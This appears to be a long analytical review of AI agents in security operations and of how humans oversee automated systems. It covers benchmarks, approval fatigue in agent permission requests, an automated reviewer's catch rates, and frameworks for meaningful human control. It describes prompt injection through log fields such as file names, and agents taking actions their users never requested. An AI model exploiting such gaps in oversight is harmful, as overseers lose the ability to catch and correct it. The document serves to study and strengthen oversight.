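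The trial also allows a rough comparison between the agent alone and professionals. Analysts without AI caught 79% of malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. The agent made no mistakes on the same collection, but with only 11 malicious emails in it, the agent's true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, the agent caught about 80% of malicious emails, and about 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious. These results suggest that the agent catches about as many malicious emails as a professional and raises far fewer false alarms.

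The pay scheme may explain some of those false alarms. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they could expect more points from flagging an email whenever it seemed more than 20% likely to be malicious. They also worked from screenshots and prepared files, without the tools and colleagues they would normally have.

Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports gains for a different product. In this benchmark by an industry association, 148 participants investigated two alerts, some by hand and others with Dropzone AI, a commercial system that investigates alerts. They had to decide whether each case needed further action:

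| Alert | Correct by hand | Correct with Dropzone AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to stored files | 68% | 97% | 45% |
| Failed logins | 63% | 85% | 61% |

If the decision was yes or no, guessing would give 50%, so the manual results are surprisingly low for alerts that SOCs see every day. Two alerts are too few to show how the product handles a full queue. The association does not say in the post who paid for the study.

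The Cloud Security Alliance presents the results as evidence about fatigue. The completeness of investigations fell from the earlier alert to the later one, by 29% when analysts worked manually and by 16% when they used the product. But the later alert may have been harder or less suited to the scoring. A study of fatigue would need to follow analysts through a shift and vary the order of the alerts.

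### Investigation benchmarks

Benchmarks test a model's own ability to investigate. The results from July 2026 by Kassianik and colleagues look excellent until one compares them with a control in which the models answered without seeing any logs:

| Model | With logs and tools | From the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
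| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Splunk published the exercise in 2017, so the answers were probably in some models' training data. Memorized answers would not help an analyst investigate a new intrusion. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra could answer few of the questions from memory, so their results are better evidence of investigative skill than Claude Opus 4.8's slightly higher score.

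The exercise also guided the agents. For 23 of the 31 questions, it gave them the answers to earlier ones, and after a wrong answer they received a hint and lost some points. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, because extra searches helped little once it had missed the important field.

The scores were also unstable. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test later in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. OpenAI had changed the status of their account between the tests, but the researchers could not tell whether this caused the drop. A SOC that buys access to a model may see similar changes without changing anything itself.

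Other benchmarks also supply a starting point. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) generated 7,542 questions about records in 57 log tables. Each question gives one fact from an attack and asks for a connected one. An analyst investigating an alert has a similar fact to start from, but an analyst hunting for an intruder who has triggered no alert does not.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested that harder task by having AI agents search databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records for malicious events, without guiding questions. In April 2026 the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the events on average. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the benchmark came from the security vendor Simbian, which eventually tested 11 models and allowed 50 searches per hunt. None reached the pass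 mark, which required finding more than half the events for every type of attacker activity.

Newer models have since appeared, so 3.8% is a poor guide to current ability. The result also understates how often an agent would notice an intrusion, since finding one event is enough to start an investigation. If each intrusion left ten events and the agent had an independent 3.8% chance of finding each event, it would notice about a third of intrusions, which would still be too few to rely on.

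Anand and colleagues found the opposite problem, that models often flagged harmless activity as attacks. They built 51 scenarios and tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. In triage on the public part of their data, every model detected all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 80% of the harmless pieces of log.

GPT-5 flagged only 8% of them, but the harmless cases averaged between 14 and 15 pieces each. If one flagged piece is enough to keep a case open and errors are independent, about 71% of harmless cases would stay open, compared with the 5% assumed in the filter example. Such a system needs a further step that weighs all the pieces together before it gives a verdict.

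### AI in working SOCs

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 usable questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned computer commands, typically what a command found in a log would do. A further 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Analysts mostly used the model to understand or describe evidence, and reached the verdict themselves. The *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, likewise reports that analysts preferred evidence and context to help them make their own decisions.

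This was partly due to the set-up. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and the company prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but could not look up who had run it, so it was poorly equipped to judge an alert. The analysts were volunteers, one of them sent about 600 of the questions, and Singh and colleagues did not grade the answers. The study is good evidence of what analysts wanted from a chatbot in 2023, but it provides little evidence about agents that can search the logs themselves.

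In later studies, researchers worked inside SOCs and built tools with the staff. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students spent six months with the security team of a multinational company. With the staff, they built tools that looked for the cause of an incident, identified computers and wrote database searches. Analysts were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts trusted the agent more as they shaped its behaviour.

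Analysts who work with a tool give it some of the local knowledge it would otherwise lack, and they learn where it tends to go wrong. But regular use and trust show only that people find the tool helpful, not how many attacks it misses. Analysts might come to trust a tool that closes too many alerts, because it rarely bothers them.

The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 had noticed this risk. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but rejected them for detection and incident analysis. As they delegated more, they worried less about false alarms and more about everyone missing an attack because they relied on the model. They were still keen to adopt the technology, partly because competitors were doing so. Some of the earlier interviewees probably based their views on models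 much weaker than today's.

There is little evidence of what happens outside such projects. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit discussions for *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* because researchers knew little about how security staff use the tools that vendors sell as autonomous.

### Errors that reach an analyst

AI errors are easiest to catch in cases that an analyst will open anyway. In tests by Anand and colleagues, the most common of these errors was false suspicion, as the models reacted strongly to unusual file names and bursts of activity. A person who knows that the company makes a large backup every night can quickly dismiss an alert triggered by it.

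People are worse at this without such knowledge. In Bono's trial, analysts correctly judged the emails with planted "malicious" verdicts to be harmless only about half the time, whether or not they saw the verdicts. The emails were probably hard to judge, since even analysts who saw no AI verdict often found them suspicious. A false "malicious" verdict usually only wastes time, unless the system has already locked somebody out.

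Language models can also invent evidence or misstate it. Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together were more readable and consistent, and took less effort.

If a model's report cites a login that never happened, an analyst who searches for the record will discover the error, and a link beside each claim makes that search almost instant. A misinterpretation of a real record is harder to catch, because the link works and the analyst has to repeat the model's reasoning to find the mistake.

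Omissions are even harder to detect. Suppose the report on the accountant correctly describes both logins but leaves out a new rule that forwards incoming email to an outside address. Checking every statement wouldn't reveal the missing rule, because they are all true. An analyst would find it only by examining the account independently or following a checklist that includes forwarding rules.

Anand and colleagues found that when models correctly identified an attack, their explanations usually captured its main features without adding false details. This is encouraging for correctly escalated cases, but the finding does not cover explanations for attacks that a model wrongly classifies as harmless, where a convincing explanation would do the most damage.

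### Errors among the closed alerts

Analysts can often recognise a real attack that an AI system would dismiss, if they get to see it. In Bono's trial, some malicious emails had a planted "harmless" verdict that only people using AI could see. People without AI judged 83% of these emails correctly, but those who saw the verdict judged only 54% correctly, which suggests that they trusted it too much.

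Bono concludes that there is little point in having analysts review emails the agent considers harmless. The numbers also support a different policy of having analysts review a sample of closed cases without seeing the verdict. They would catch more of the errors, but this would not reduce the work of reviewing the sample. In the filter example, analysts checking a tenth of the closed alerts would catch a missed attack about every 12 days without seeing the verdict, compared with every 19 days if they saw it.

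A filter that learns from past decisions may close an alert about an unfamiliar attack. For example, if an intruder uses a normal administrative tool in a new way, the filter may have seen that tool only in harmless alerts. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training filters on earlier data and testing them on later data, which at least shows how they cope with change. Human experts also depend on familiar patterns, but they can ask the administrator whether the activity was planned, so they could catch some unfamiliar attacks if the alerts reached them.

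A second AI system can recheck closed alerts without getting tired, but it helps only if it makes mistakes on different alerts from the first. Suppose a team receives 20 true alerts a day, each of two filters wrongly closes 5% of them, and the team closes an alert only when both filters agree. If the filters' errors are independent, both will close a true alert 0.25% of the time, so the team will miss one attack every 20 days. If they wrongly close the same alerts, the team will still miss one a day. Two products built on the same language model may be closer to the second case, even if they have different names.

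Anand and colleagues show that several models can miss the same thing. In one task, five models looked for 19 connections that intruders had used to move between machines, and found 3, 7, 1, 1 and 6 of them. Those numbers add up to 18, so at least one connection was missed by all five. This does not prove that the models shared a weakness, because with miss rates this high, all five would miss about six of the 19 even if their errors were independent. Still, if five such models agree that nothing happened, their agreement is weak reassurance.

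A human reviewer is more likely to fail on different cases from the model, but not if the reviewer reads only the model's summary. Both can also miss an attack for the same reason, for example because a router keeps no logs.

Attackers can deliberately cause errors through prompt injection, because much of the text in security records comes from outside the organisation, including email subjects, file names and text typed into login forms. Thurner and colleagues did not include this risk in the list they gave interviewees, but interviewees repeatedly raised it themselves. Anand and colleagues did not test attempts to deceive the models, so their error rates apply only when attackers are not trying to deceive them.

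An analyst who reads the original record would probably notice an instruction in a file name, because file names do not normally contain instructions. A false but ordinary-looking label, such as a backup tool's name on a malicious program, could fool a person too. But if either one misleads the AI system, the system closes the alert and no analyst reads the record. A team can reduce this risk with a fixed rule outside the model, such as always sending alerts about administrators' accounts to a person, because text in a log cannot create an exception to the rule.

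## How well people supervise fast automated systems

Plans for AI in security work usually rely on people to catch the machine's mistakes. People have supervised automated systems in power stations, cockpits and missile batteries for decades, and psychologists were studying how well they did it long before AI agents existed. Their findings are mostly discouraging. Recent experiments with AI agents have had similar results, though some of the failures look fixable.

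### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, asked what is left for the operator once engineers have automated most of a process. The answer was to watch the machine and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. The argument that automation makes people worse at this runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers automate the parts of the work they understand best, so the operator keeps the parts that nobody knew how to automate. These are mostly rare and difficult.
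2. Difficult cases need skill, which fades without practice. An operator who once ran the plant by hand every day now does so only in emergencies.
3. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Somebody who has been running it has that picture already, but somebody who has only watched must build one while the fault gets worse.
4. Watching does not keep people alert, because they soon get worse at noticing rare signals.

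The more the machine can do, the less prepared the person is when it fails. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes that switching from monitoring to controlling itself takes time. Having an unskilled person do the monitoring would not help either, because they would not know what to look for, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains.

Suppose a SOC gives an agent all its routine alerts. One analyst used to handle forty a day and knew what the administrator's scans looked like and which servers sent large files at night. Two years later, at 3 a.m., the agent fails to resolve a slow intrusion and passes it to the same analyst, along with the results of 48 searches. The analyst must handle the hardest case of the year with little recent practice and without knowing what has happened on the network that week.

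Bainbridge also anticipated the problem of supervising a computer that decides faster than a person and uses more data, and called this an "impossible task". The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should overrule it.

The ironies mean that the failures left after automation are harder for people to handle, not that automation makes things worse overall. Commercial flying has become far safer since 1983, while cockpits have become more automated. Most security alerts also leave more time than a failing engine does, so an analyst can often spend ten minutes working out what has happened.

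### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists call it complacency when an operator stops checking a machine because it has always been right. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the machine did not flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in 2010 and concluded that they come largely from where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other work at the same time. Experts were prone to both, simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

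In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the engine failures the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability switched between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. An analyst who supervises an agent while working on other cases is in a similar position to the volunteers who missed the most failures, particularly if the agent performs steadily.

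Some reduction in checking is sensible, though. If an agent is wrong about one case in 1,000 and a careful check takes five minutes, finding one error takes about 83 hours of work, or $5,000 at the earlier assumed wage of $60 an hour. That is worth spending to catch an intrusion but not a needless password reset. People are complacent only if they check less than the stakes justify, and they rarely know the error rate needed to judge that.

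### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can launch missiles at them with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

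A British military inquiry found that the Patriot system's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The criteria for such missiles were very broad, the aircraft's descent met them, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly was probably not working. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to recognise a false alarm. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

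The crew had the authority to refuse and a minute in which to do it, twice as long as the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded. But almost everything they knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it. An analyst is in a similar position when they must approve an agent's request to disable an account and can see only the agent's summary.

Base rates mattered here too. A US Defense Science Board task force later counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engagement, so even a very small misclassification rate was likely to endanger somebody. The task force recommended giving operators more control. A SOC can usually decide more slowly than the Patriot crew could, because waiting another minute does not put the analyst's life at risk and most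 containment is reversible.

### How often people approve what agents ask

The best current data on supervising agents come from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands on a user's computer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates alone do not show carelessness, because a careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to engage more with a plan for the whole task than with individual commands.

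To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a programming task and replace one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, catching about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline, called approval fatigue, is the counterpart of alert fatigue for people who answer permission requests. An automated reviewer, a separate AI model that checks each action against the user's instructions, stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

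Anthropic reports how often the testers and the automated reviewer disagreed, from which one can work out the rest:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how often people caught the machine's errors. The automated reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of them, or 5%. Requiring both to approve every command would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0%, with the automated reviewer alone, to only 89.6%. The testers did worse on the commands that the machine missed than on the others, possibly because the danger in those commands was harder for both to detect.

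Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated reviewer. The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own at risk, so they probably took less care than people do with their own files. In an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and Anthropic wrote then that the reviewer should not replace careful human review of important systems. The August results mainly cast doubt on how much of human review is careful.

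Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files or being open to such misuse, and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

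Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit, even if an organisation treats it as evidence of trust in the agent.

But fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The session took about 11 minutes. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. In another group, a model handled eight of the harmless actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. That group approved 46% of the unrequested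 actions, so having fewer requests to answer did not make them stricter.

Participants seem to have judged whether an action looked useful, not whether anyone had authorised it. When asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Approving the phone call was not a serious mistake, but in a SOC the same habit could lead an analyst to let an agent isolate three extra computers because it seems prudent.

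Experienced users may supervise AI agents differently rather than less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They had in effect moved from approving steps (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). The interruptions show that these users were watching some of the time, but they don't show how many errors the users missed.

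### Checking without finding the defect

People who do check an agent's work may check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions. The researchers then traced how far each of 71 attempts at these tasks got:

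| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. They missed the most defects when they checked diligently but not in a way that could have revealed the problem. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

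An analyst can easily make the same mistake with the accountant's login. Suppose an agent concludes that the login was harmless because the Warsaw address belongs to a VPN provider. Looking up the address again would confirm who owns it, but not whether the accountant uses that VPN. A check is of little use unless it could prove the conclusion wrong, as phoning the accountant could.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts in which they missed it. Time spent was a better guide, with successful attempts averaging 10.8 minutes and failed ones 5.8. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful attempts not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A SOC that measures its reviewers by activity, such as clicks or cases closed per hour, could reward the ones who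 miss the most.

The tasks were short and artificial, and their difficulty varied greatly. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in another task. The 39% figure therefore depends on these particular defects and is weak evidence of how often people would catch an agent's mistakes in general. The finding that checking often fails to produce relevant evidence probably applies more widely.

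### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, asking them about everything may be less safe than asking them about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. The probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, including this one, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each one. Reliability is 0.5 at the 50th request, reaches 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

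Take a hypothetical day on which an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, in random order. An automatic guard decides which actions to send to the reviewer and lets the rest through. The table assumes that the guard finds half of the dangerous actions when it sends only 10, and nine of them when it sends 40:

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous ones among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions let through |
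|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 0.94 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

If the guard sends few actions, the reviewer never sees some of the dangerous ones, and if it sends everything, the reviewer becomes too tired to notice some of them. Sending 40 works best here, but only because the guard is fairly good at picking out dangerous actions. Its 40 must include at least 60% of the dangerous actions to beat sending everything, and a random choice of 40 would include only 40% of them.

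The result also depends on the order of the requests. In this model, an extra request can do harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest requests first, reviewing extra ones at the end of the day would do no harm and might catch a dangerous one. A SOC can sort finished cases by risk, but not live requests from agents waiting for an answer.

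Turan ran the model on 125 actions that an AI guard had scored for risk. With C = 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for sending everything. With C = 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% for sending everything.

These are simulations, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. Turan also decided which actions counted as dangerous and put 83 of the 125 in that category, a far higher share than a real agent would propose. Results from Anthropic's testers give some support for the decline, since their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%, but the model's reviewer starts out perfectly reliable and the testers were never close to that. If reviewers caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, they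 would catch 1.1 of the 10 dangerous actions when the guard sent every request and 1.5 when it sent 40. Sending fewer requests would still be better, but reviewers would catch few dangerous actions under either policy.

### Skill loss

Reviewers take longer to regain lost skill than to recover from tiredness, which can pass overnight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the work, critical judgement and awareness of what the agent is doing. People maintain these abilities by searching for evidence, weighing explanations and solving problems, but they now hand this work to agents, so newcomers may never acquire the abilities.

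Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents, because developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later reviewers even less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

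Some direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found a growth of the relevant type about 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

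The programming study gives mixed support. Skill mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who rarely did, although one might expect them to do worse if agents were rapidly eroding skill. Dissanayake and colleagues tested only 36 people in a single session, so they could easily have missed a slow decline.

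Security analysts learn the job by doing tier 1 triage, which is the work SOCs most want to automate. A SOC that gives all of it to an AI agent can rely for some years on analysts who learned by doing it themselves, but when they leave, it may have nobody who can tell a good investigation from a bad one.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. The difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Someone who stops doing look-ups by hand may get worse at them but better at spotting a weak investigation. Nobody appears to have measured whether the gain makes up for the loss.

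### Remedies for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support reviewers, including breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, planted errors and asking reviewers for their own view before they see the machine's output. They do not test these measures, so evidence for each one has to come from elsewhere.

Rotating reviewers helps with fatigue. In Turan's model with C = 25, two reviewers who each took 50 of the 100 requests would catch 8.7 of the 10 dangerous ones, and four who took 25 each would catch all 10. Rotation would help much less with reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when fresh. A new reviewer also starts without knowing what the agent has been doing, which the model doesn't account for, so changing reviewers in the middle of an incident could do more harm than good.

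Regular practice without the agent is the obvious way to counter skill loss. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. For a SOC, this could add little extra work. In the earlier example, a tool cut the time to handle an alert from 11 minutes to 5.5. If analysts handled every tenth alert without it, the average would rise to about 6 minutes, or 10% more work. But practice on routine alerts maintains only routine skills. To stay ready for the cases that an agent cannot handle, analysts would also need exercises based on difficult intrusions.

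Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention, and may also make them more alert. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true effect could be much smaller. If the effect is real, an occasional planted error will not keep reviewers alert for long.

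Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the participants learned how well their solutions had worked, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks. A SOC that plants errors should at least tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed and what check would have exposed them.

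Showing reviewers the evidence before the machine's verdict addresses automation bias. In Bono's trial, security analysts who did not see a false "harmless" verdict were right far more often than those who did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evidence an approval request should contain. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called "report" and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

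Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, made 12 decisions each. None of them saw a verdict:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

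More information helped the volunteers a good deal. The effect of arranging it better is less certain. After adjustment, the last two rows differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to stay suspicious. Reviewers who see one unsafe request in a thousand would probably do worse with any of these designs.

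Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This should prevent the agent's answer from influencing theirs, but they have to repeat much of the investigation, so it suits a small sample of cases better than the whole queue.

Better evidence also takes longer to read. The clearest design doubled the median decision time to 33 seconds, which is longer than the fastest recorded breakout time. At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing every command from an agent that runs one every 3.2 seconds, as VAULT PANDA's did, would take ten or eleven people.

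## What makes human oversight meaningful

A supervisor influences an action only if it would have gone differently had they judged it differently. An organisation could hire ten or eleven reviewers so that a person approved every command a fast agent ran, but the outcomes might still not depend on what the reviewers thought. Mitchell and colleagues similarly write that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

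The phrase "human in the loop" blurs this distinction, partly because it comes from several fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system. An analyst who clicks "approve" without reading may only be helping to train the system.

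### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in 2000, roughly as follows. The last column adds the usual "loop" terms, though people draw the boundaries differently:

| Level | What the computer does | Person's position |
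|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | No automation |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
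| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

A human is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Levels 5 and 6 look similar on a screen, but if the analyst is away, the computer waits at level 5 and acts at level 6.

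Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that a system's level of automation can differ between stages of the work: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The university's agent, for example, had a high level for collecting records and a low one for acting on them. An analyst may therefore have full authority over the final action but depend on the machine for the facts, as the Patriot crew did. The levels describe who acts and when, but not whether the person is able to judge.

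### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for meaningful control. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the conditions to apply more widely. They start from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but does not have control in this sense.

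The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. They explain it with "what if" tests borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For an agent that isolates infected computers, the tests might be:

- If the computer were not infected, the agent would leave it alone.
- If it were infected, the agent would isolate it in a wide range of circumstances.
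- If people had a good reason to keep an infected computer connected, such as a patient who depended on it, the agent would leave it connected.

A good record is not enough to pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. An agent could be right about the accountant's Warsaw login only because it treats every address owned by a hosting company as hostile. The same rule would lock out an employee whose VPN uses such an address.

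The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink. The condition can fail even when everyone means well. A vendor's engineers might know that their agent misreads the logs of a certain router, but assume that customers will check. The customer's head of security might accept responsibility, but believe the agent reads every log correctly. Neither the engineers nor the head of security would then meet both requirements.

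Together, the conditions allow control from a distance, because the person whose reasons count may be a designer or lawmaker rather than the operator. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good behaviour. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is therefore to blame.

### Conditions for an effective overseer

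Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask about the supervisor instead of the whole system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only with:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does, or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it.
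- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep their attention on the job.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and other interests do not get in the way.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An analyst who had no chance to understand a decision was therefore not overseeing it effectively, and does not deserve the blame if it goes wrong.

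Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. Their conditions are therefore more useful for identifying bad oversight arrangements than for confirming good ones, so a SOC still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Four supervisors

Suppose an agent operating at level 6 announces that it will disable an account in 20 seconds unless the analyst objects. The analyst has causal power only if they are looking at the screen and not working on another case. They also have little time to learn anything. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to decide on the clearest approval requests, so at least half of those decisions would have missed the 20-second deadline.

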